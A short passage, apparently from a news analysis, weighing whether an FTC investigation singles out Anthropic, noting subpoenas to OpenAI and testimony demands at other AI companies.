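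The evidence of unequal treatment is mixed. OpenAI also received a subpoena, and the FTC's spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received demands to testify, without naming them. The agency plans to send demands to more organisations. If it asks the other leading developers the same questions about their incidents, it will be much harder to argue that officials are using consumer law to punish Anthropic.
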